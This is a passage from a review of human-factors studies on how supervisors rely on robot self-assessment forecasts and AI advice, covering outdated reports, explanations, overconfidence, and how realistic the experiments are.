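Conlon and colleagues gave participants one report at the start of a short task. On a longer task, relying on an outdated report can lead to large losses. Ten minutes into the slow crossing, the chance of arriving in time has dropped to 25%. If the robot could still turn back without a penalty, a supervisor who kept relying on the old forecast would lose 27.5 points on average.

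Event-triggered reassessment can give a supervisor a new forecast, but the only supervisor in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* was the system's designer. It is therefore unclear how often ordinary supervisors would notice an updated forecast and act on it in time.

### Keeping the supervisor's own judgement

A supervisor who simply follows the report doesn't use their own knowledge, such as having heard the rain. The experiments suggest that this happens. People followed random robot reports, and some abandoned correct answers when an AI or a chatbot disagreed. These effects occurred within a single session, so they don't show whether supervisors become worse at judging a crossing after months of relying on forecasts.

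In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people became better at following correct suggestions and rejecting incorrect ones when the AI asked them questions. Showing the AI's confidence also helped. Before giving its forecast, the robot could ask whether the supervisor knows of any recent change to the ground. The supervisor might then mention the rain before an 85% forecast makes it seem unimportant.

Explanations have mixed effects. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations citing specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched. But in a 301-person experiment reported in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The full seven-item report for the crossing could have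 the same effect.

Supervisors can also misjudge their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their ability tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. A supervisor who overrates their skill at remote driving could make the same mistake by taking control from a robot that would have done better alone.

### How close the experiments come to real supervision

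The participants in both robot studies were online workers, and Jones and colleagues' first experiment used psychology students. Li and Steyvers paid participants $1.25 plus a bonus of up to 50 cents. No participant risked losing a real robot, and most had little information besides the report. An experienced supervisor who knows the environment might gain less from an accurate forecast and be harder to mislead with a wrong one. But someone watching several robots might have less time to question a report than a participant with a single task.

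*Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study closer to real conditions, in which 21 people worked with a live ground robot as it explored an area. The robot predicted its competency before the mission and updated the prediction during it, while the participants had other tasks to complete. The project page does not give the results.
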